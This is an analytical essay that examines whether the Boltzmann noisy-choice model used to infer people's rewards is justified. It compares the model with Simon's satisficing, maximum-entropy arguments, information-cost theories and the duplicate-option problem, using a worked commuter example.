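In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon describes a person selling a house who considers any offer of at least $15,000 satisfactory. The seller may receive offers one at a time and have to accept or reject each before seeing the next. Simon considers the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. One of his replies is that a seller who gets offers in sequence doesn't have both available at once. Another is that the two-way division can be a good approximation when extra money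 adds little value beyond a certain point.

Simon wanted a theory of choice that people could carry out. He saw no evidence that anyone facing a complex choice performs the calculations that maximising requires. To show how much work satisficing can save, he examined two chess positions from the middle of a game. He estimated that sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for moves that led to clearly won positions, he could examine fewer than 100 of them.

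Later researchers have kept this meaning. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, survey more than 60 years of work and define a satisficer as someone who searches for an option that meets an aspiration level and doesn't optimise. Jeon and colleagues also describe satisficing as picking an option above a satisfactory threshold, but their equation applies the threshold to the average. Suppose a company sells half its houses for $10,000 and half for $20,000. Its average price of $15,000 meets a $15,000 threshold, but Simon's seller would have refused the $10,000 sales.

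The commuter can also satisfice in Simon's sense. Suppose they consider the three routes in random order each morning and take the first one worth at least 1. They take A or B, whichever comes up first, and never C.

| Commuter | Route A | Route B | Route C | Average reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 1.5 | 0.901 |
| Simon's satisficer, threshold 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.693 |

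Both commuters have the same average reward, and so the same shortfall, but only the Boltzmann commuter ever takes the worst route, C. If roadworks close A, Simon's satisficer takes B every morning, while the Boltzmann commuter still takes C on about three mornings in ten.

Maximizing entropy does not recover the satisficer's choice probabilities because many distributions have the same average. If the probability of C is q, an average of 1.5 requires a probability of 0.5 + q for A and 0.5 − 2q for B, and q can be anything from 0 to 0.25. The satisficer refuses unacceptable routes, so q = 0. Entropy is highest at q = 0.116, where the commuter takes C on some mornings and makes up for it by taking A more often.

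Maximizing entropy leads to a different distribution under Simon's own constraint. If the observer knows only that the commuter never accepts a route worth less than 1, the distribution with the highest entropy is an even split between A and B, with no exponential term.

Putting Simon's threshold of 1 into Jeon and colleagues' equation gives an even worse prediction. The average reward must then equal 1, so the shortfall is 1 and β is zero. The model therefore predicts that the commuter takes each route a third of the time, including the one they would always refuse. Simon's satisficer averages 1.5 with the same threshold, because the first acceptable route often has a reward above 1.

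The threshold alone also doesn't determine a satisficer's average reward. A commuter who always considers B first takes B every morning and averages 1, but would average 2 with the same threshold if they considered A first. To predict the average, an observer would have to know the order in which the commuter considers the routes, which neither β nor ε describes.

A is as far above B as B is above C, but an observer who applied the Boltzmann model to a long record of the satisficer's trips in random order would conclude that A and B are equally good and that C is terrible. A satisficer's choices show which options are acceptable but show little about how the acceptable ones rank.

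So the two ideas are not equivalent. The theorem shows only that each average reward corresponds to one β. Jeon and colleagues write that the model represents a satisficing person "without implicitly adding in any other assumptions about the human's choice". That fairly describes an observer who knows only the average reward, but it doesn't follow that a person with that average reward chooses as the model predicts.

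### Requiring at least the threshold

A threshold is normally a minimum. A student who needs 50 marks to pass doesn't throw away marks on reaching 60. In their main text, Jeon and colleagues describe a person whose choice is ε-optimal on average, a phrase that usually means within ε of the best. Their equation instead requires the average to equal the threshold exactly. The more natural condition is

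Σ p(c) r(c) ≥ r_max − ε.

If random choice, which has the highest entropy, already meets the threshold, it is the solution and β is zero. If random choice falls below the threshold, the solution must meet the threshold exactly, because with any higher average one could shift the probabilities slightly towards equality, raising the entropy while still meeting the threshold. The solution is therefore the same as before, with a positive β.

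For the commuter, random choice earns an average of 1. The two versions of the condition agree above that level and differ below it.

| Threshold | β if the average must equal it | Probability of C | β if the average must be at least it | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2.38 | 0.008 | 2.38 | 0.008 |
| 1.5 | 0.834 | 0.116 | 0.834 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | −0.834 | 0.616 | 0 | 0.333 |
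| 0.1 | −2.38 | 0.908 | 0 | 0.333 |

The difference matters in the fourth row, where a commuter would be content with an average of 0.5 and can exceed it by choosing at random. Under the exact version, they must favor bad routes and take the worst one more than six mornings in ten, which no ordinary idea of satisficing implies.

Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, model a decision-maker who puts as little effort as possible into deciding while earning at least a given average reward, like a high-school student who does just enough work to pass. If effort is measured by how far entropy falls below its maximum, this is the maximum-entropy problem with a minimum average reward. They show that the problem can also be reversed, with the decision-maker earning as much as possible within a fixed limit on effort. Their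 example is a scientist who keeps improving an article until the deadline.

The "at least" condition gives a reason for the usual practice of keeping β at zero or above. It also rules out, by assumption, people who reliably get the opposite of what they want. But it doesn't bring the model any closer to Simon's, because the minimum still applies to the average.

### Trading reward against the cost of deciding

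Neither version explains why anyone falls short of the best. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) starts from the explanation that deciding takes time and effort. Jeon and colleagues cite this work as complementary to theirs and say it leads to much the same interpretation but is more complex than they need.

In Ortega and Braun's account, a person starts with prior probabilities p₀(c), which describe how they would choose without thinking. Thinking changes these to p(c), and larger changes take more effort. To find a formula for this effort, Ortega and Braun consider a person who narrows down a set of possibilities. They assume that the effort depends only on the smaller set's prior probability and is greater when that probability is lower. They also assume that effort adds up, so narrowing in two stages takes the same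 effort as doing it all at once.

Only a logarithm has these properties. For example, reducing eight equally likely routes to one takes three halvings. The probabilities multiply, since ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛, while the costs must add. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the cost of reaching a set with probability P is −(1/β) log P. Ortega and Braun compare this to a single gas molecule moving freely in a box. Pushing the molecule into a smaller part of the box takes work that grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the volumes.

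The person then chooses the probabilities that give the highest average reward after subtracting the cost of deciding:

Σ p(c) r(c) − (1/β) Σ p(c) log(p(c)/p₀(c)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The best trade-off is

p(c) = p₀(c) exp(βr(c)) / Σ p₀(c′) exp(βr(c′)).

If the prior gives every option the same probability, p₀ cancels and the Boltzmann model remains. For the commuter with β = 0.834 and this prior, some possible behaviours compare as follows.

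| Behaviour | Average reward | Cost of deciding | Reward after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with equal probabilities | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann (0.616, 0.268, 0.116) | 1.5 | 0.24 | 1.26 |
| Simon's satisficer (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| Always A | 2 | 1.32 | 0.68 |

The commuter could raise their average reward from 1.5 to 2 by always taking A, but that would take another 1.08 units of effort. This shortfall in reward, which Jeon and colleagues had to assume, now follows from the theory.

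This account also gives β a meaning, which is how much effort a person will put into deciding for a given reward. β is high when deciding takes little effort, so people with more time to think should have a higher β. Researchers can test this with timed puzzles. The threshold argument doesn't lead to this prediction, because it doesn't connect the shortfall to anything else about the person.

Ortega and Braun point out that the same mathematics can be read as a rule for estimation or as a rule for action. An observer who knows the average reward can use it to find the distribution with the highest entropy, while a person who can reduce their uncertainty by only a limited amount can follow it to get the highest average reward within that limit. Jeon and colleagues use it for estimation, so a person's choices could differ from the formula without contradicting their argument, though they would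 contradict Ortega and Braun's theory of action.

Another difference is the prior, which allows for habit. Suppose the commuter, before thinking, would take B 60 per cent of the time and A and C 20 per cent each. With the same rewards and β, the formula gives A a probability of 0.401, B 0.523 and C 0.076. The commuter takes B on most mornings even though A is better. Ortega and Braun also use the prior to answer a common objection to the Boltzmann model, which is that it keeps the odds between two options the same whatever else is available. They reply that a change in the option set may change the prior and β.

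The prior lets the model explain more behaviour, but it makes the reward harder to infer unless the observer can measure the habit separately. In this example the habit makes B three times as likely as A before any thought, which has the same effect on choice as adding (log 3)/β, or 1.32, to B's reward. An observer can't tell from choices alone whether the commuter likes B or is merely used to it, and one who assumed an equal prior would wrongly conclude that the commuter prefers B.

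The cost formula is open to doubt, particularly its assumption that costs add up. A commuter with a navigation app can find the best of a thousand routes about as easily as the best of eight, so the logarithm may measure their effort poorly. Gottwald and Braun assume only that reducing uncertainty always has some cost. Many cost formulas meet this weaker requirement, and most of them lead to other curves. But Gottwald and Braun also partly defend the logarithm. Under many other formulas, a person can save effort by splitting a decision into stages, so the logarithmic cost may be what remains when no better strategy can reduce it.

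The theory also seems to require too much of the person, because someone who can't find the best route is supposed to find the best balance between reward and effort, which is a harder problem. Working out how much effort to spend on that problem would be harder still, and so on without end. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by proposing that the person solves no such problem and just searches at random until time or energy runs out, while an observer uses the formula to describe the results. This works only if such a search produces the right probabilities.

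### Searches that produce a Boltzmann choice

Ortega and Braun's example is a person who draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and keeps the highest number seen. A commuter who chose this way would look at a set number of routes at random, perhaps the same one twice, and take the best. With two looks, the commuter takes A with probability 0.556, B with 0.333 and C with 0.111. The odds are 5 to 3 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C. The Boltzmann model requires these odds to be equal because the gaps in reward are equal, so no β fits this commuter.

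A commuter who looks at a few routes and keeps the best also uses only their ranking. If the reward of A rose from 2 to 100, the commuter would still take it five times in nine, whereas the Boltzmann model with the same β would make A almost certain. Ortega and Braun prove that the gap between the two kinds of choice shrinks exponentially as the number of looks increases. But when the gap is small, both choosers take the best option nearly every time, so the result is little help in modeling people who often make mistakes.

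*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a search that matches the Boltzmann model exactly. The person draws an option at random from the prior and looks at its reward. They accept it with probability exp(β(r(c) − r*)), where r* is a target reward, and otherwise draw again. Suppose the commuter's prior gives each route an equal chance of being drawn, β is 0.834 and the target is 2. They accept A whenever they draw it, B 43.4 per cent of the time and C 18.9 per cent. Their final choices are therefore in the ratio 1 to 0.434 to 0.189, the same as in the Boltzmann model.

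Like Simon's satisficer, this commuter stops at the first route they accept, but their threshold varies randomly. Accepting routes with these probabilities is equivalent to drawing a new threshold before looking at each route, at a distance below 2 that follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/β, or 1.20. Simon allowed that a seller's acceptance price might change over time, but that is a much less specific assumption. The exponential in the Boltzmann model comes directly from the exponential in the acceptance rule, so the search shows how a person could choose this way but gives no separate reason to think that people do.

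Ortega and colleagues prove that the match with the Boltzmann model is exact when the target is at least as high as the best available reward. If the commuter aims for 1 instead, they accept A and B whenever they draw them, and C 43.4 per cent of the time. The probabilities become 0.411, 0.411 and 0.178, which don't fit the Boltzmann model for rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If β then becomes very large, the commuter stops accepting C and becomes Simon's satisficer. In this family of searches, the satisficer accepts only options that meet a modest target, while the Boltzmann chooser aims for the best reward but often accepts less.

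The search is more practical than checking every option because the effort doesn't depend on the number of options, provided the spread of rewards stays the same. When Ortega and colleagues simulated it with a million options, the number inspected before acceptance grew roughly in proportion to β, while the average reward rose by less and less.

Even so, the Boltzmann commuter searches more, looking at an average of 1.85 routes before accepting one. A satisficer with a threshold of 1 who draws routes in the same way looks at an average of 1.5 and earns the same average reward. But the satisficer's behaviour has about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, at 0.49 against 0.24. The two measures of effort therefore give opposite rankings, and in Simon's chess example the player saved effort by examining fewer positions.

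## What the entropy derivations leave unproved

Researchers sometimes defend the Boltzmann model as the one that assumes least. Daniel Filan suggested this in December 2020 on AXRP, his podcast about AI safety research. His guest, Rohin Shah, had written a paper on learning people's biases along with their goals. The paper begins with many strange ways in which people fall short of the best choice. Filan wondered whether these failures might favour the Boltzmann model, since a modeller who doesn't know how people go wrong could use the model with the fewest assumptions.

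Shah replied that the true entropy maximum is a person who picks uniformly at random. Filan answered that random choice is the Boltzmann model with β set to zero. Shah granted this, but said that nobody could learn a reward from such a person, because the model assumes that their choices don't depend on the reward. He mostly agreed with using the Boltzmann model, though his reason was that it makes better actions more likely and rules none out.

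The commuter with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 illustrates Shah's point. If the only constraint is that the probabilities add up to one, entropy is highest when each route has a probability of one third, and this would still be true if the rewards were 0, 1 and 2. Reward affects the probabilities only through the constraint that the modeller adds.

### Why should the average be what we know?

Here are four facts an observer might know about this commuter, with the maximum-entropy distribution for each. The squared shortfall is 0 for route A, 1 for B and 4 for C.

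| What the observer knows | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average reward is 1.5 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| The commuter takes the best route two mornings in three | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| The average squared shortfall is about 0.65 | 0.576 | 0.348 | 0.076 |
| The commuter never accepts a route worth less than 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average reward is 1.5 in every row, but only the first row is a Boltzmann distribution for these rewards. The second describes someone who usually picks the best route and otherwise chooses at random. In the third, probability falls away from the best route like one side of a bell curve. The fourth is Simon's satisficer. Jaynes's principle gives no reason to start from one of these facts rather than another.

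Average reward is also an odd thing to treat as known, because in reward inference the observer doesn't know the reward. Physicists face a similar objection, since they derive the Boltzmann distribution from an average energy whose value they never know. Caticha (2012) replies in *Entropic Inference* that they need to know only that average energy is the relevant quantity, not its value. They can then leave the multiplier β free and estimate it from a thermometer or other data. An observer of the commuter could likewise leave β free and estimate it from data.

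But this reply requires a reason to think the quantity is relevant, and Caticha says modellers must find one case by case. He argues that in physics, thermal equilibrium makes average energy the relevant quantity, rather than, say, average squared energy. Jeon and colleagues have no comparable argument for average reward. They take the idea of a threshold from Simon, but his threshold applies to each option and leads to the last row of the table.

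The feature version does better here because assuming a linear reward makes feature averages relevant to how much reward a person earns. But Caticha warns that information can be complete for one question and incomplete for another. A gas's average energy is enough to work out its temperature but not to find a particular molecule. Similarly, the averages for the motorway and the toll bridge are enough to match a commuter's average reward, if that reward is linear, but not to work out how often the commuter takes each route.

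An observer who leaves β unknown still commits to a view of what the commuter will do, as a puzzle that Friedman and Shimony published in 1971 shows. Caticha explains the puzzle with a three-sided die, but three routes work equally well. Suppose the observer considers every average reward from 0 to 2 equally likely, finds the Boltzmann distribution for each, and averages the results. The forecast is 0.382 for A, 0.236 for B and 0.382 for C, so an observer who claimed to know nothing now thinks the commuter is less likely to take B than either of the other routes.

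Caticha attributes the mistake to building the forecast around this particular average. Numbering the faces of the die in a different order would have made a different face unlikely. Complete ignorance gives equal probabilities, but a modeller who uses a Boltzmann model with an unknown β has already assumed that one particular average matters. The model is therefore a hypothesis about people, and adopting it means assuming more than Filan's suggestion implies.

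### From a record of trips to a constraint

Observers see individual trips, not the averages of a probability distribution, so they have to turn the record of trips into a constraint. The usual rule sets the model's average for each feature equal to the average in the record. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, argues that Jaynes's justification for this rule is unsatisfactory, and that other possible rules lead to very different probabilities.

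The rule is safest with a long record. Suppose the second commuter takes the motorway on eight of the first ten mornings. The usual rule sets the motorway average to 0.8. Caticha instead treats the weight θ as unknown, gives it a prior, and updates on the trips. In the notation used for features earlier, the most probable weight then satisfies

model average = recorded average + (1/n) × (slope of log prior at θ),

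where n is the number of trips. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, the slope is −θ, and the model average comes out at about 0.71. After 1,000 trips with the same proportion on the motorway, it is 0.799. The correction works much like the penalty on large weights that Ziebart and colleagues used, so modellers can deal with this part of the problem.

It is harder to decide which averages to use. Caticha points out that anyone who has the data can also compute the average of any function of it, such as its square or cube. An observer who counts motorway trips and bridge trips can also count the trips that used both. If the observer adds that third average, the three constraints and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fix the probabilities of all four routes, so maximizing entropy has no effect. With only the first two averages, maximizing entropy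 makes motorway use and bridge use statistically independent. The modeller's choice of features therefore determines how much of the answer comes from the data rather than from the maximum-entropy principle.

Caticha concludes that the maximum-entropy method can't be applied to data alone, because the modeller also needs to know that a particular average carries the relevant information. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but Caticha thereby concedes the objection for models of human choice, since the psychological claim has to come from outside the method.

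### A forecast is not a description of a person

If a fair coin has landed under a cup, someone who hasn't looked should give heads a probability of one half, even though the outcome is already fixed. Maximum-entropy probabilities likewise describe what an observer who knows only an average should expect. Reward inference, however, uses them as a model of the person, and assumes that the person's choices vary from day to day even when their wants stay the same.

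The two readings can agree about a single morning but disagree about a series. Consider again the observer who gives equal odds to the true rewards and to a rival hypothesis that swaps those of A and B. Suppose the commuter then takes B ten mornings in a row. If the commuter makes a fresh Boltzmann choice each day with β at 0.834, every trip multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 2.30, and after ten trips they stand at about 4,200 to 1. If the commuter instead chose once, on the first morning, and has kept to the same road out of habit, the record contains only one choice and the odds are 2.30 to 1. The observer can't determine from entropy which of these cases applies.

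Wolpert (2005), in *A Predictive Theory of Games*, separates two kinds of uncertainty. A player may choose partly by chance, so a strategy is a set of probabilities. An outside scientist doesn't know the player's strategy and needs a second distribution, over all the strategies the player might have. Wolpert applies entropy to this second distribution, and a Boltzmann choice then appears only as an approximation to the most probable strategy. He expects the approximation to improve as the number of players grows and warns that it may be poor in small games, so it may also be poor for one person choosing alone.

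He also shows that a sensible forecast can make rational people look irrational. Suppose two friends meet every week at one of two cafés. Meeting at the better café is worth 2 to each of them, meeting at the other is worth 1, and missing each other is worth nothing. Either café can become their custom, because neither friend gains by going to the other one alone. An observer who considers the two customs equally likely gives each friend an even chance of being at the better café. If we read that forecast as a description of how each friend behaves, they seem to choose at random, and β is zero. That looks irrational, because someone whose friend chose at random would do best by always going to the better café. But both friends are perfectly rational, and only the observer is uncertain about where they meet.

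Jaynes also argued for maximum entropy by counting the possible records. For the three-route commuter, these are all the ways to average exactly 1.5 over twelve mornings.

| Mornings on A, B and C | Number of possible records |
|---|---|
| 6, 6, 0 | 924 |
| 7, 4, 1 | 3,960 |
| 8, 2, 2 | 2,970 |
| 9, 0, 3 | 220 |

The Boltzmann model predicts 7.4, 3.2 and 1.4 mornings, closest to the largest group. Over longer periods, nearly all the records with the right average come close to the Boltzmann proportions. In *Maximum Entropy Principle in Statistical Inference*, Jizba and Korbel (2019) mention a related reason for the principle's standing in physics: many physical systems move towards maximum-entropy states over time or stay extremely close to them.

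The count is informative about a commuter only if every record with the right average is equally likely. Simon's satisficer never takes C, so one who averages 1.5 over twelve mornings always produces one of the 924 records in the first row. Constant collisions remove any such regularity from a gas, but people's habits can last for years.

The best reply to this objection is to defend the Boltzmann model as a claim about the person. Cundy and Filan (2018) do this in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They justify the model with Ortega and Braun's theory that making decisions uses resources, so the probabilities describe how the person decides. But the theory needs evidence from how people behave.

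Caticha replies more generally that a judgement about probabilities, though subjective, can still be objectively right or wrong, depending on whether its predictions succeed. Physicists have this kind of evidence for the Boltzmann distribution, which accounts for the observed spectrum of radiation from hot bodies. The guarantee about log loss can't replace such evidence, because it doesn't show that the inferred rewards are correct.

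### Counting the same option four times

Suppose a new map divides route C into four routes because the road has four exits into the same car park. The commuter doesn't care which exit they use. The observer's option set now has six options, with rewards of 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. If the shortfall stays at 0.5, the condition on the average becomes

(2x² + x) / (x² + x + 4) = 1.5,

where x again stands for exp(β). This simplifies to x² − x − 12 = 0, so x = 4 and β = log 4, or 1.39.

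| Option set | β | Route A | Route B | Route C in total | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 2.30 |
| Six routes, shortfall still 0.5 | 1.386 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 4 |
| Six routes, β still 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.457 | 0.198 | 0.345 | 2.30 |

Redrawing the map changes the model's predictions, although nothing about the commuter justifies the change. If we hold the shortfall fixed, the commuter looks more rational and the odds of A over B rise, even though neither road has changed. If we hold β fixed instead, those odds stay the same, but the model predicts that the commuter will take C three times as often.

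Economists usually illustrate this problem with buses. A traveller likes the car and the red bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Under the Boltzmann model, each of the three options has a probability of one third, so the traveller goes by bus two thirds of the time. Most people would expect the car to keep its half and the two buses to share the rest. Pitis credits the underlying objection to the economist Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960, and gives a modern version in which a language model has eleven equally good responses to choose from, but ten are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann model gives the paraphrases about 91 per cent of the probability and the one different response about 9 per cent.

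A little algebra shows where the extra probability comes from. Group the options into clusters whose members all have the same reward, and let n(k) be the number of options in cluster k. The Boltzmann model is then equivalent to choosing a cluster with probability

P(k) = n(k) exp(βr(k)) / Σ n(k′) exp(βr(k′)),

and then picking one of its members at random. Size has the same effect as a bonus of (log n(k))/β added to the cluster's reward. One could drop n(k) and choose between clusters by reward alone, and researchers have tried a more flexible version of this idea on demonstrations with a robot arm.

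The bonus can distort an inferred reward. Suppose the commuter chooses among three routes with β at 0.834, while the observer uses the same β but assumes six routes, because the map divides C into four. The commuter takes C on 11.6 per cent of mornings, so each of the four supposed routes appears on only 2.9 per cent. To explain such low numbers, the observer has to place C's reward 3.66 below A's, when the true gap is 2.

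In this example the observer could notice that the four routes are the same. In many tasks, though, the options vary continuously, so there is no natural way to count them. For example, a driver on a 60-kilometre road might be free to travel at any speed from 30 to 60 kilometres an hour, taking between one and two hours, with every speed equally rewarding. If we spread probability evenly over speeds, the driver has a two-thirds chance of going faster than 40 kilometres an hour and arriving within an hour and a half. If we spread it evenly over journey times, the chance is one half. Both distributions maximise entropy, but on different scales. Pitis notes that a modeller who extends the Boltzmann formula to continuous actions has to choose such a scale as an additional input.

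It is also unclear which options the person considers. Cundy and Filan point out that people crossing a city choose between a few familiar methods, such as walking and taking a taxi, rather than all the paths they could physically follow. Someone might take a taxi because they never thought of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if it would be fastest. An observer who assumes they considered every possible path may conclude that they love sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan keep the exponential rule but apply it to routines as well as single actions, so they have to decide which routines the person has available.

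The standard reply is to maximise relative entropy,

−Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a prior q with its sign reversed. With an unequal prior, the modeller can give A and B one third each and each version of C one twelfth. At an average reward of 1.5, the solution is then the original one, with β at 0.834 and a total of 0.116 for C. The same method deals with speeds and journey times. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, require that the result not depend on the coordinates used to label the possibilities. Once the driver has a prior over speeds, the corresponding prior over times follows from it, and the two calculations agree.

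This solves the mathematical problem, but the modeller still has to find the prior. In the example, the modeller had to know that the four routes were really one before giving each a twelfth. Pitis suggests the nested logit model as another remedy. It sorts similar options into groups and lets the modeller set how much a group gains from having more members. With no gain, the two buses share one half of the trips, and with full gain they take two thirds, as in the Boltzmann model. At a setting halfway between, the two buses count as √2 options and take 59 per cent. The modeller also has to supply the groups and the setting.

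In language-model training, the prior is often available. Pitis notes that the usual objective penalises departures from a reference policy, which is a model whose probabilities a computer can calculate. People have no reference policy that an observer can read. Estimating the prior from their past choices is also difficult, because habit and reward have the same effect on behaviour.

### Other measures of spread

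Even with the constraint and the prior settled, the exponential form depends on using Shannon's formula to measure spread. Another natural measure is 1 − Σp(c)², the chance that two of the commuter's mornings, picked independently at random, involve different routes. Like Shannon's entropy, it is zero when one route is certain and largest when all routes are equally likely. But its derivative contains p where Shannon's contains log p, so maximising it makes a route's probability rise linearly with its reward, as long as no route's probability reaches zero. A third measure, the sum of the square roots of the probabilities, is also smallest when one route is certain and largest when all are equally likely.

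| Measure to maximise | Average reward 1.5 (A, B, C) | Average reward 1.7 (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's entropy | 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 | 0.752, 0.197, 0.052 |
| 1 − Σp² | 0.583, 0.333, 0.083 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |
| Σ√p | 0.628, 0.243, 0.128 | 0.769, 0.163, 0.069 |

At an average of 1.5 the three are close. If the commuter follows the Boltzmann model, an observer would need about 220 mornings, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 for it over the second row. At 1.7 the difference matters more, because the second measure rules out C. If the commuter then took C even once, the observer would have to reject the true reward, which is the problem the noisy choice model was meant to avoid. This is a fair reason to prefer Shannon's entropy to the second measure, but the third also keeps every route possible.

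Pitis has a different argument for Shannon's entropy. All three measures give the same results as members of the Tsallis family of entropies. In a numerical test, Pitis fixed the values of two actions and drew the values of the others at random 500 times. Of the members he tested, only Shannon's entropy kept the odds between the first two actions constant. This constancy is independence of irrelevant alternatives, the same property that gives the wrong answer about the buses. It is therefore a good argument for Shannon's entropy only when the options are not near-duplicates.

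The best-known defence comes from Shore and Johnson, who argued in 1980 that any consistent method of inference has to use Shannon's entropy or its relative version. Jizba and Korbel list the requirements for the discrete case as five axioms:

- The method gives a unique answer.
- Relabelling the possibilities makes no difference.
- Treating separate subsets of the possibilities one at a time gives the same result as treating them together.
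- When independent systems have independent constraints, analysing them separately or jointly makes no difference.
- With no information, the answer is equal probabilities.

The fourth axiom does most to single out Shannon's entropy. Suppose one person takes the motorway on 80 per cent of mornings, and a stranger in another country crosses a bridge on 40 per cent. Maximising Shannon's entropy gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, that both happen on the same morning. Maximising 1 − Σp² gives 0.35, which Shore and Johnson would reject because it treats the stranger as slightly more likely to cross the bridge when the first person takes the motorway.

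Jos Uffink thought their proof assumed too much. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995), he concludes that the proofs that only Shannon's entropy meets the requirements are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The Rényi entropies, a class of measures, satisfy the reasonable requirements. Maximizing one of them gives the same probabilities as maximizing 1 − Σp², because both rank distributions in the same order.

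Jizba and Korbel trace the disagreement to how Shore and Johnson used the fourth axiom. Shore and Johnson assumed that joint probabilities must be products whenever the constraints contain no information about a link between two systems. Jizba and Korbel reply that having no information about a link is different from knowing that there is none. In the example, both measures reproduce the 80 per cent and the 40 per cent, so they give the same answers about each stranger alone and differ only about the link. Jizba and Korbel show that Shannon's entropy is the only choice if an axiom of "strong system independence", which requires the product, is added. They consider this axiom unsuitable for some strongly correlated physical systems, and give examples from quantum mechanics and proton collisions.

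Caticha and Giffin rebuild the argument on a version of the axiom that they find more convincing. It covers only systems that the modeller already knows to be independent, and they impose the product form of the joint distribution as an extra constraint. They then ask which entropy gives the same answer whether the systems are treated together or separately. They find that a family of entropies does this for identical systems, but only the logarithmic entropy does it for all possible independent systems. Their argument starts from the goal of one method for every problem, so it is less convincing to someone content to use different measures in different fields.

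The dispute has continued. Oikonomou and Bagci (2018), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating*, argued that Rényi entropy violates Shore and Johnson's axioms. *Comment on “Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data”* (2019) found mistakes in their reasoning and no violation. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) advises against using Shannon's form for strongly correlated systems. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) proposes a further axiom, that it should be impossible to infer an entropy's adjustable parameter from a completely uniform distribution. Among two broad families of entropies, only Rényi's satisfies this axiom.

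A modeller who considers different people's choices unrelated has good reason to use Shannon's entropy, because the product rule is then a reasonable assumption. The reason is weaker for commuters who respond to the same traffic reports. Either way, these axioms describe how an observer should reason from an average, so a commuter can break all of them without making a mistake.

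## The minimal view: better options likelier, every option possible

Someone who rejects every derivation so far can still have a reason to use the Boltzmann model. In his conversation with Filan, Shah said that a model of human choice has to give every action a decent amount of probability and better actions more than worse ones, and that nothing else about it matters. He called the Boltzmann model a "pretty reasonable" way to get both. On this minimal view, the exponential is a convenience, and any curve with the same two properties would do.

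### What each requirement does

If every option has some probability, no single choice can rule out the true reward. But a choice can mislead more the less probable it is under the true reward, so it matters that Shah asked for a decent probability and not just one above zero. Each choice multiplies the odds between two hypotheses about the reward by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to that choice. If the true hypothesis assigns every option at least 5 per cent, one choice can shift the odds against it by a factor of at most 20.

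The Boltzmann model sets no such minimum on an option's probability. Strictly speaking, it meets Shah's requirement only when the gaps in reward are moderate, or when the modeller assumes that some share of answers is random, as Christiano and colleagues did.

If better options are likelier, the observer can rank the options by how often each is chosen. Suppose a commuter chooses from the same three routes every morning and over a long record takes A most often, then B, then C. The observer can conclude that A is better than B and B better than C without knowing anything else about the curve relating reward to probability. Without this requirement, the observer could learn nothing about the rewards from the record, as is the case with a person who chooses uniformly at random. But the order of the frequencies doesn't show how much better A is than B.

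Here are some ways of choosing among routes with rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| Rule | A | B | C | Every option possible? | Better options likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | Yes | Yes |
| Highest reward after adding normal noise | 0.639 | 0.269 | 0.093 | Yes | Yes |
| Best route nine mornings in ten, otherwise random | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 | Yes | No, B and C tie |
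| Simon's satisficer, threshold 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No | No, A and B tie |

The commuter in the second row misjudges each route by a random amount, drawn from the same bell curve each time, and takes the route that looks best. Statisticians call this the probit model. Its noise is set so that, if A and B were the only routes, this commuter would choose A as often as the Boltzmann commuter does. Both rules meet both requirements, so the requirements don't determine which rule to use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise describe the Boltzmann model as only one of several plausible accounts of noisy choice. They point to models, widely used in market research, in which people maximise randomly disturbed values.

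### How much the curve matters

Suppose a person comparing options in pairs picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C equally often. How often they pick A over C depends on the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice.

On the logistic curve, which is the Boltzmann model for two options, the odds multiply. Odds of 7 to 3 at each step give 49 to 9 overall, or 84.5 per cent. With normal noise, 70 per cent corresponds to a gap of 0.524 standard deviations, and double that gap, 1.049, corresponds to 85.3 per cent. A linear rule adds the same number of percentage points for each unit of reward, so 20 points above one half become 40, which gives 90 per cent.

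| A over B, and B over C | A over C: logistic | A over C: normal noise | A over C: linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 70% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 90% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 100% |

In the first row the three curves are almost the same. In the second row, even an observer who knew the two 70 per cent figures exactly would need about 12,000 comparisons of A with C, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 between the logistic curve and normal noise. About 200 would separate the logistic curve from the linear rule. Once each step is at 75 per cent, the linear rule reaches certainty and no longer keeps every option possible.

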